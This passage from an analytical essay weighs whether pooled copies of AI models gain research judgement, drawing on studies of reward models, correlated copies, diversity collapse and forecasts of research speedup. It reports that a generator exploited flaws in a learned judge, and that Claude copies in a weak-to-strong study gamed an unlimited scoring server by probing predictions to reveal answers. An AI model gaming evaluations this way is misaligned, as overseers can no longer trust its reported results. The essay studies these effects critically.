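For example, Gu and colleagues trained an idea generator to score well with a model that had learned the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their three language-model raters. A second judge deducted points for ideas that misrepresented earlier work, repeated it, or were impractical, unimportant or incoherent. Without the second judge, the generator produced ideas that Terra itself disliked, and Terra preferred the ideas from the version with both judges in 69 of 76 comparisons. The model of Terra's preferences was fairly accurate on ordinary ideas, but training had evidently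 led the generator to ideas on which that model was wrong.

Gu and colleagues also rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that promotional wording wouldn't raise its score. The full version beat a version without this step 45 to 31, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with both safeguards, the two human researchers preferred the ideas from their own generators to GPT-4.1's in only 36 of 60 comparisons. That result could also be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models by then.

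Pooling experience across copies would make this problem worse if the copies all trained against the same judge. They could produce thousands of ideas a day that exploit the same flaw in that judge, and another copy with the same training might not notice anything wrong. A company could have people check samples of the ideas, but that would be expensive, and in *TASTE* experienced researchers often disagreed about proposals even after discussing them.

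### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, compares research decisions by people and by Claude. It uses sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful direction and the session later recovered. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

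The judge preferred the step proposed by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it was 64%. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports 60% for Mythos, which is too low. It also reports 50% for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's text gives no figure for that model, which appears only in a chart.

The blog also argues that at 50%, a researcher's judgement is no longer better than the AI's. That would be true of a random sample of decisions, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which favours the AI. Anthropic points out that the comparison isn't like for like, and reports a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

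The overall win rate depends on how common each kind of moment is. If a quarter of decisions were like the first set and the rest were like the second, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would win 31% of the time. A suggestion that lost could still be nearly as good as an excellent step by the researcher.

The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the same 129 cases than Opus 4.5 had five months earlier, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. The second test shows that the Claude judge doesn't simply favour Claude, though it might rate suggestions that resemble its own more highly.

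The cases also involve fairly local judgement, such as what to check next when a run has crashed. Researchers get quick feedback on these decisions, which fill most of a working day. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also does not say that the models improved by training on research sessions, so the result does not show what caused the progress.

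### Learning from what worked

Anthropic's judge had information about what happened next, which citations and preferences lack. A developer could use the same kind of information in training, by asking which of two ideas worked when somebody tried both rather than which one people liked or cited.

Published papers are a poor source of such answers because they mostly leave out failures. Suppose one method works in five of ten attempts, and a more popular method works in ten of 100. If only the successes are published, there will be five papers on the first method and ten on the second. A model trained on those papers could easily learn to rate the second method as more promising, although the first is five times as likely to work. The copies' own logs would include all 110 attempts, so a model trained on the pooled logs could learn the actual success rates, which can't be worked out from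 the published papers.

In the discussion *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a commenter suggested a way to still get some answers from the literature. An attack called DiffAttack defeated DiffPure, a previously published defence against attacks on AI models. A tester could take a model whose training stopped between the two, ask it how to beat DiffPure, and compare its proposal with DiffAttack. Many such cases would make a test of foresight that doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, though it could still penalise a good idea that nobody had tried.

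The evidence on whether models can predict results is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. But Fan and colleagues cite work by Si, Hashimoto and Yang in which language models' overall judgements of ideas did not always predict the quality of the resulting research. Even a model that predicts results well may choose experiments badly, because an experiment with a predictable result teaches little. If a model is 99% sure that one run will succeed and gives another even odds, it will usually learn more from the second.

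Fan and colleagues' own method, privileged hindsight distillation, uses later evidence to revise a model's written guidance without changing its weights. A student model judges proposals using a scoring guide, a set of rules and some notes. A teacher model can also see what happened afterwards, including the results, later papers and citations. When the student gets a proposal wrong, the teacher works out why and revises the written material. If the student had accepted an unsupported claim of novelty, for example, the teacher might require stronger evidence for such claims. A check rejects any revision that reveals an outcome, and the rest are kept only if they improve judgements on proposals that weren't used to write them.

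With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, this raised the share of proposal pairs that the student judged correctly from 57% to 67%. The share was 53% when the teacher couldn't see the later evidence, so the gain apparently came from hindsight. This comes close to showing that written notes can transfer judgement to new cases. However, all the reported scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test had about 30 pairs and the student judged about three more of them correctly. The answers counted as correct also came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, so the student may partly have learned to agree with other language models.

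Direct experimental results would be better, but producing them takes computing power. Tong and colleagues' training pairs contain 1.44 million entries. If each entry were a five-minute experiment on one chip, producing as many labels would take about 120,000 chip-hours, or five days on 1,000 chips. If each were a day-long experiment on 100 chips, the total would be about 3.5 billion chip-hours, or nearly five months on a million chips. A company could therefore use this method to train judgement about small experiments but not large ones.

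It might not need so many. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Each experiment can also appear in many pairs, so a thousand experiments on the same problem give 499,500 possible comparisons, although these contain much less information than 499,500 separate experiments would. If the same pattern held for experimental results, a modest pool of copies could collect the most useful part of the data fairly quickly, and enlarging the pool further would add less and less.

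## How much each additional copy contributes

Copies of a model start from identical weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. A company that runs a thousand copies therefore doesn't have a thousand independent researchers. How much another copy adds depends on how alike the copies are and on what the company does with their work.

### Copies that share the same errors

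Suppose a company asks N copies to estimate how useful an experiment would be, and averages their answers. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. The N copies therefore reduce the error only as much as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent copies would, and this is their effective number. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are worth about 5 independent ones, a hundred about 9, and a thousand about 10. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies the company adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for information sources in general and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

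The formula assumes that all the copies are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the company takes a simple average.

### Copies that look for the best idea

Similarity does less harm when each copy proposes an idea and the company keeps only the best one. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of N independent ideas lies on average about

(0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴

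standard deviations above the mean, according to an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The second copy adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the 1,001st adds 0.0003.

If the values of the ideas have correlation ρ, for example because all the copies favour the same weak approach, the expected value of the best idea shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the values were independent. The table compares the two uses of copies.

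| Copies | Effective number when averaging, ρ = 0.1 | Expected best idea, independent | Expected best idea, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

If the correlation between copies is 0.5, averaging their estimates is never more accurate than averaging two independent ones, however many copies the company runs. In a search, where the company keeps only the best result, a thousand such copies still do as well as about 55 independent ones. Exact duplicates help less, because if a thousand copies come up with only ten different ideas, the company gets the best of ten.

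The search figures also assume that the company can recognise the best idea. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the longer a list is, the less likely the entry that scores highest on an imperfect measure is to be the true best. The company could have many copies rate every idea and average the ratings, in which case the first formula applies again. In the earlier example, one copy's ratings correlated at 0.3 with true value, and its pick from 1,000 ideas was about one standard deviation better than average. Averaging the ratings of a thousand copies raises this gain to 3.2 standard deviations if their errors are independent, 2.3 if the errors correlate at 0.1, and only 1.3 if they correlate at 0.5. In this example, the company therefore loses more when copies have similar judgement than when they have similar ideas.

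### How similar copies are in practice

Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave questions to teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated the effective number of copies from the variety of the answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model agreed so often, even before communicating, that the effective number would not exceed about 1.1 for a team of any size.

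On arithmetic problems without multiple-choice options, 30 copies that only reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about six. When the copies read each other's answers instead, the 30 were equivalent to 1.8. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% in both cases. Copies that saw answers to unrelated questions showed about as much variety as those that reconsidered alone, so the improvement apparently came from reconsidering.

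Two copies that both know the answer will agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors. That may partly explain why the copies of the 32-billion model were even more alike than those of the 7-billion model. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how far copies were right and wrong on the same questions, and found a fixed ceiling there too.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents of different kinds could match or beat 16 identical ones. In their model, each independent line of reasoning uncovers a fraction α of the remaining evidence, so K lines leave at most (1 − α)^K of the evidence undiscovered. If α is 0.3, 16 copies that reason the same way leave 70% undiscovered, while two that reason differently leave 49%.

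All this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. Research has more room for variety, but *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) found a similar convergence on 11 optimisation problems, which are somewhat closer to research. It used teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. After agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in a single round.

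In experiments by Ann and colleagues, mixed teams scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 when members read each other's solutions. Same-model teams, which have less variety to lose, scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher. These differences are small, and the researchers ran most of the arrangements only five times.

### Experiments at once and experiments in sequence

Even copies with nothing in common would learn less from experiments run at the same time than from the same number run in sequence. Suppose a company wants to find the highest learning rate at which a model trains without failing, and each run shows only whether one rate is too high. A single copy can halve the range with every run, so ten runs in sequence narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Ten copies that each test a different rate at once split the range into 11 parts and learn which part contains the limit. The company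 would need 1,023 copies to match the ten sequential runs in one round.

Doing runs one after another helps when each result determines the best next run. If a company instead wants to know how often one method succeeds, a thousand runs at once are as informative as a thousand in a row.

Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off for the training of neural networks in 2018. A network adjusts its weights after each batch of B examples, which different machines can process at the same time. The number of adjustments it needs is roughly

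S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B),

where S_min is the fewest that could suffice and B_crit is the critical batch size. If B is a tenth of B_crit, doubling it cuts the number of adjustments by 45%. If B is already ten times B_crit, doubling it cuts them by less than 5% and uses almost twice as many examples.

The critical batch size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for the video game Dota 2, and grew as training went on. Early in training, almost any example gives a good direction for updating the network. Later, the signal in each example is small compared with the noise, so finding the right direction takes many examples. Research judgement may work similarly. A few copies could be enough to learn that very high learning rates fail, while subtle lessons about which projects succeed might benefit from the experience of thousands.

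Mathematicians have studied a similar question with bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly between options, such as slot machines, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In 2013, Eshcar Hillel and colleagues analysed k players trying to find an option close to the best. If the players share their results only once, they learn about √k times as fast as one player, and in general they can't do better. If they share several times, they can learn about k times as fast, and the number of exchanges they need grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. A thousand copies that shared once would therefore learn about 32 times as fast as one copy, and a few more exchanges would give them most of the remaining speedup.

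These results are encouraging for copies that pool their lessons every night, but they assume a fixed list of options. In research, results often suggest experiments that weren't on the original list, and no copy can run those until the earlier results are in.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, measured the effect of adding workers in automated research on software. Going from one worker to 15 made runs 6.6 to 7.3 times faster, so each worker contributed a little less than half as much as one working alone. After a quarter of the token budget, the larger teams' programs took 337 more clock cycles than the smallest team's. By the end, the difference was within four cycles. The larger teams therefore learned less per token at first but eventually caught up.

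### Patel's power law

In December 2025, Patel guessed that additional copies of an AI system would learn less that was new than earlier ones. In his example of AI consultants, each of the first thousand copies learns a great deal and each of the next thousand learns less. He doubts that the millionth would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he wouldn't be surprised if learning grew as a power law in the number of copies.

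Patel gives no formula, but in the simplest version the share of useful lessons that a pool of N copies still lacks is proportional to

N^(−a).

To halve what it lacks, the pool has to be four times as large if *a* is 0.5, and 1,024 times as large if *a* is 0.1. Nobody has measured *a* for learning on the job, so the guess doesn't yet predict how large a pool is worth having.

A power law could arise because some situations are common and a great many are rare. Suppose the frequency of a situation falls with the square of its rank, so that the hundredth most common comes up a ten-thousandth as often as the most common. After a pool has handled n cases, the chance that the next case is new to it falls roughly as 1/√n. A pool that had handled a thousand cases would find about 3% of new ones unfamiliar, and one that had handled a million would find about 0.1% unfamiliar.

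Research may depart from the pattern of diminishing returns in two ways. A single unexpected result can open up a field, so a copy that sees something the others missed could contribute more than thousands of ordinary ones. Some lessons also can't be learned from small samples. Detecting a weak early sign of success can take several thousand projects, in which case the second thousand may add more than the first.

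### Nine copies and a shared forum

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment with a pool of copies doing research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

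The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak model)/(ceiling − weak model).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and a method reaches 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

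Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Each copy of Claude then worked in its own isolated environment, with no fixed procedure. The copies posted findings on a shared forum, could download each other's code, and could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies' best method recovered 0.97.

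The copies devised new methods rather than only tuning existing ones. One copy scored each training example by how well the weak model's label fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, kept the higher-scoring half, and recovered 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

However, 0.97 against 0.23 isn't a fair comparison between copies and people, because the two researchers spent much less than 800 hours and only tuned existing methods. Unlimited submissions also let copies adapt to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

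The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, so its success wasn't limited to one dataset. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried a third, which had recovered 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly and that the idea itself may be sound, but they acknowledge that the copies' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

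Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting a team of nine copies. They either gave each copy a different, rather vague research direction or let the copies choose their own. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished higher.

To see why, the researchers sorted every idea into 11 families of methods and measured how evenly the copies spread across them. Without assigned directions, the copies soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The shared forum did not prevent this diversity collapse. In earlier trials, having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than assigning vague directions, partly because those ideas also clustered around self-training.

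Wen and colleagues say that if only results matter, it is debatable whether such research needs taste or just diversity. Their comparison suggests that diversity matters a great deal, but people supplied it by choosing the nine directions. That choice is little work compared with 800 hours of experiments, yet it is the kind of decision that requires research judgement.

The study doesn't show how much each copy contributed, because it has no comparison with one copy working for 800 hours or with nine copies that couldn't communicate. In less formal trials, Wen and colleagues found that copies did best when every finding from the forum was already in their own files. With a search tool, they found only what they thought to look for, but browsing also turned up other results.

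### What a team should forget

A shared history can also hold a team back. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (October 2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly improve a program and receive a score for each version. Progress eventually stalled for a single agent, for four agents working separately, and for a team of four that could see each other's programs. Tan and colleagues then gave one stalled run of each kind 30 more attempts per agent under two conditions, in which the agents either kept their whole history or started afresh with only the best program so far.

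The task came from a programming contest about drawing rectangles on a grid. The gains in the table are averages over three repetitions, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Agents | Score when stalled | Gain with history kept | Gain with history discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 880,753 | 1.6% ± 0.2 | 4.5% ± 2.1 |
| Four, separate | 984,380 | 1.9% ± 1.5 | 7.0% ± 3.3 |
| Four, sharing programs | 951,931 | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 9.2% ± 6.9 |

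Discarding the history also cost only slightly more than half as much as keeping it, because the agents didn't have to reread long records. With only three repetitions and such a wide spread, the team's 9.2% could easily be much too high or too low. But the results from all three arrangements go in the same direction, so the basic finding is probably right for this task.

The evidence that sharing made forgetting more effective is weaker. The team started from a lower score than the separate agents and, despite its larger gain, finished slightly behind them, at about 1.04 million against 1.05 million. In longer runs on four tasks, a team that shared programs and discarded its history three times beat four separate agents by 10% on average. But the separate agents kept their histories, so the result combines the effects of sharing and forgetting.

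Tan and colleagues found that agents became more cautious as their histories grew. In the contest task, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before its first fresh start, and the agents' reasoning fell to about a quarter of its earlier amount. On another task, speeding up a small program, single agents spent two thirds of their budget on turns that produced nothing, almost always because they had decided that no further progress was possible. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and a team that discarded its history reached 1,077.

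A pool's records may still be worth keeping. Losing them does little harm in these tasks, because the best program already contains most of what worked and a fresh agent can repeat a failed attempt for a few cents. But if an attempt took six months in a laboratory, repeating it because the record was lost would waste another six months. A later model would also need records of failures to learn which kinds of attempt succeed.

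A better solution may be to keep everything but show each copy only a little of it. The system built by Zhang, Ji and colleagues stores every program and result, but each worker starts every attempt with a fresh context containing only its assignment, its current program and the latest feedback. An advisor, which also starts afresh each time, reads a summary of the whole search and decides what each worker should try. The summary separates ideas that failed a proper test from ideas that were never properly tested, for example because the code crashed.

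When Zhang and colleagues let workers see beyond their own assignments, the final program was 224 cycles slower in a full run. They also describe a run of a different system in which an agent used an old note to add a missing feature to a leading program, which it couldn't have done if it had deleted its history. So a pool should probably store the full history for training and occasional searches, but give working copies only the current best result, a short account of what has failed and a clear assignment.

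### When less communication leads to the truth

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related effect in models of human science in 2007. In his models, a community of scientists chooses between an established treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this. Each scientist tests whichever treatment she thinks is better, and updates her beliefs on her own results and those of her neighbours. If everyone comes to believe that the new treatment is worse, nobody tests it any more, so the mistake is never corrected.

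Suppose ten scientists each run a small trial, and each trial has a 30% chance of making the new treatment look worse. If they pool their results at once, they have ten times as much data, so the chance of a misleading result falls to about 5%. But in those cases, all ten give up together. If they work separately at first, about three will be misled, but the chance of all ten being misled is about six in a million. The others keep testing and can correct the three later.

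Zollman compared communities in which every scientist saw everyone's results with rings in which each scientist saw only her two neighbours' results. The rings found the better treatment more often but took longer. In 2010 he showed that stubbornness has a similar benefit, because stubborn scientists keep testing a treatment that looks bad. Communities with both stubborn members and little communication did badly, since their members could disagree for too long.

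In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found the effect only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small trials and a slight difference between the treatments. In easier cases, full communication was about as reliable as limited communication, and it was faster. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the model's simplifying assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication varied greatly with the circumstances.

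A pool of thousands of copies that can run large numbers of cheap experiments is closer to the easy case, so immediate sharing should rarely mislead it. Choosing between whole research programmes is closer to the hard case, because each programme gives few results and luck affects all of them. Copies also begin with the same beliefs, so they lack the variety of opinion that protects a human field. But a company can order some copies to keep testing an unpopular idea, which nobody in Zollman's models could do.

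*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of open-ended idea generation, reports that larger groups and denser communication made agents settle on ideas too early. It traces the problem mainly to how the agents influenced one another, not to any weakness of the models. The warning is similar to Zollman's, although language models don't choose experiments as his scientists do.

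### Making copies less alike

The remedy that uses the least compute is to give each copy a different assignment, as the Anthropic researchers did. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the advisor that assigns the work used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Leaving copies to coordinate through notes seems less reliable. In one run of another system, two agents built the same feature from the same starting program and got the same score. They then both built the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

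A company can also control when copies share. Ann and colleagues recommend having agents write proposals independently before the company chooses among them. They suggest sharing scores, short descriptions or causes of failure instead of complete solutions, but they haven't tested which works best. Criticism helped when a fault was easy to find. On a packing problem, where a bad solution weighed too much, mixed teams that exchanged criticism produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while same-model teams did so in two out of ten. On a problem where faults were hard to locate, the mixed teams never produced a valid solution, while the same-model teams did so six times.

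Different instructions make copies behave differently without changing their weights. When Yang and colleagues gave eight debating agents different personas, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.4% to 85.7%. But when eight agents voted without debating, personas raised accuracy only from 90.5% to 93.7%, so most of the improvement in the debate was a recovery of accuracy that debating had lost.

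Using different models helps more. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing three model families raised the ceiling on the effective number of copies from 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of questions, from 1.8 to 2.9 on another, and from 1.2 to 1.8 on a third. These are large percentage gains, but three truly independent copies would still have been worth more than any of the mixed teams. Ann and colleagues also measured an advantage for mixed teams, but it nearly disappeared when they left out one of the three problems in the comparison.

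A company that mixes models of different designs also can't average their weights. Even with a single model, merging reduces variety, because copies develop more varied ideas when they train separately, and every merge makes them identical again. The company could merge every night to spread each lesson quickly, or every month to give unusual ideas more time to develop.

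## How much better judgement would speed up research

Better judgement speeds up research by getting more progress out of the same experiments. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the size of this effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model of how AI systems might take over AI research. The forecasters expect that if AI progress speeds up dramatically without extra computing power, better judgement will be the main reason.

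### Fifty times the median researcher

In the model, research effort is the product

R = T × X.

X is the experiments a company runs, which depend on its computing power and the labour available to write and run code. T is judgement, measured by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at the company has a T of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has a T of 3.7, and so makes 3.7 times as much progress with the same experiments.

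That is a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, and the forecasters apply the same factor beyond the human range. One of their milestones, the "superintelligent AI researcher", exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. It is therefore about nine standard deviations above the median, with a T of 3.7³, or about 50.

One reader of the model had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied with a survey of 12 people. If each standard deviation multiplies value by the same factor, that factor should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The median ratio of the two factors in the survey was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if she is the best of 100. The rule therefore seems to hold within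 the human range, though the sample is small. But the survey provides no evidence above that range, where the whole increase from 3.7 to 50 lies.

The model's developers say that these results deserve "a huge grain of salt", and that only some of the model's numbers are based on data while the rest are intuitive guesses. They gave the model an upper limit on judgement, so the gain from each further standard deviation shrinks as a system approaches that limit.

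In the model, a company's overall T is the average over its researchers, and AI systems replace everyone they surpass. A system with the median researcher's judgement raises the average by only about 12%, because it replaces the weaker half. A system that matches the best researcher raises it 3.4-fold. The same reader pointed out that the best few people probably matter more than their share of the average, since they set everyone else's direction. If so, AI systems would add even less until they surpassed those few.

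### One burst or a lasting acceleration

A jump in judgement doesn't speed up research for ever, because ideas get harder to find. In the model, software efficiency S (how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power) grows at the rate

R/S^β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes a year. With the same research effort, the second takes two years and the third takes four. If T jumps to 3.7 at the start, the three doublings take about 3, 6 and 13 months. By the third doubling, the company is moving slightly more slowly than it did before the jump.

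For progress to keep accelerating, judgement has to keep improving as the software does. The forecasters use the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, however, the doublings get quicker, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, a 16-fold increase in research speed, or four doublings, takes about 5.4 years with his median settings and about 2.5 years if each doubling takes 70% as long as the last.

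The forecasters estimated how fast judgement improves from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures, so their estimate does not account separately for pooling. In their model, pooling would have to make judgement improve about 26% more with each doubling of effective compute for the median case to hold a steady pace. Any improvement beyond that would make the pace accelerate.

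So even a modest effect from pooling could matter a great deal, but only if pooling kept raising the rate at which judgement improves. If a company trained a model once on all its old logs and gained nothing further from sharing, it would get one burst like the jump to 3.7.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, mentions that learning from "the whole fleet of deployed agents" might make up for how much data AI systems need. He trusts the model's predictions about when AI systems will automate research more than its predictions about what happens afterwards.

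### What choosing well can gain

Figures like 50 can be checked against how often experiments succeed. Suppose one experiment in five is useful and all useful experiments are worth the same. A researcher who chooses at random gets an average of one useful result from every five experiments, and a perfect judge gets five, so perfect selection gains at most a factor of five. If the median researcher already succeeds 40% of the time, nobody can beat her by more than a factor of 2.5. A judge could beat the median researcher 50-fold by selection alone only if the median researcher's experiments succeeded no more than 2% of the time.

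The limit is much higher if a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. In *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes for an earlier simulation, a research team with judgement T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the best one. The table shows how much such a team would gain over one that runs the first experiment it draws. In the last column, the chance that an experiment exceeds a given value falls with the square of that value.

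| Experiments the team chooses from | Gain if one in five is useful | Gain if a few are worth far more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 5.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 | 5.0 times | 28 times |

Under the assumption in the last column, a 3.7-fold gain requires always picking the best of about 17 candidates, which seems plausible for an excellent researcher. A 50-fold gain requires always picking the best of about 3,200. Copies of an AI system could easily write that many proposals, but with ratings as weak as those in the earlier examples, they would usually miss the best one.

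Judgement does more than select experiments. A good researcher may also redesign an experiment so that one run answers two questions, think of an experiment that was on nobody's list, or see that a result settles a question for ten later projects. Each of these makes the useful experiments more valuable, so the fivefold limit no longer applies. The AI Futures definition of judgement includes learning from experiments as well as selecting them, so a T of 50 isn't impossible. But most of a gain that large would probably have to come from better experiments rather than better choices from the same list.

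### Better judgement or more copies

A company that makes its AI software more efficient can either run more copies for the same money or make each copy better at research. In a rough model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, a tenfold improvement in algorithms gives ten times as much research labour if the company only runs more copies. If it can improve judgement too, he guesses that labour grows as the improvement to the power of 1.3, so a tenfold improvement gives about 20 times as much labour and a 100-fold improvement gives about 400 times as much.

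One of his reasons is that judgement might offer better returns. Even if its returns were somewhat worse, a company with two ways of using an improvement would run into diminishing returns more slowly than a company with one. He says he has no strong view on how large the effect is.

Greenblatt thinks very good judgement might be tricky to train but doesn't look that hard. A company could train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of small and large experiments. The model would then recommend the experiments likely to reveal the most and leave out those whose results it could already predict. A pool of copies could supply the training data from its own logs. This is a concrete way for pooled experience to speed up research, though the company would still have to pay for the experiments.

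His figures are about labour, and extra labour adds less progress when experiments are scarce. The AI Futures model combines labour and computing power with the same kind of formula that Davidson used, with ρ set at −0.155. It also takes roughly the square root of labour, because people or copies working in parallel get in each other's way. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. To match the 3.7-fold gain from a top researcher's judgement, a company would need about 370 times as much labour. Other weights would change these numbers, but judgement has a clear advantage because it multiplies the value of every experiment, even when the company can't run more of them.

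An earlier forecast reached a similar conclusion by guesswork. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supposed that AI systems could make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. They guessed that AI progress as a whole would then be only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to run next. If the systems also matched the best researchers at everything else, they guessed it would be 25 times as fast. The newer model has since replaced this forecast and predicts a much smaller speedup from the early stages of automation. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expected judgement to come later because code is more plentiful and easier to check, and that reasoning still seems right.

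### What people have measured

Anthropic has an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact level is somewhat doubtful, but such a steep rise is probably real.

Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still speed up research only modestly. If it did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Consistent with this, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model).

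OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. So people at both companies still do the part of the work that needs most judgement.

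Measures of coding show much larger changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relays Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review then became the constraint. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. For example, if coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, she would finish her work only about 1.8 times as fast.

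People's estimates of how much AI helps them vary. In an Anthropic survey about Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported about a fourfold gain in productivity. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR asked about value because people tend to think of speed, which usually overstates the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if the display hardly matters to her project, it would have been better judgement not to build it.

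Outsiders have tested more directly whether AI systems can do research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own questions. Still, the agents succeeded at the work that is easy to check and failed at the work that depends on judgement, which matches what the companies report about themselves.

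The pattern isn't entirely consistent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in execution as well as in judgement. They also cite an earlier study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Producing an attractive idea is evidently easier than producing a result that experts on the question will accept.

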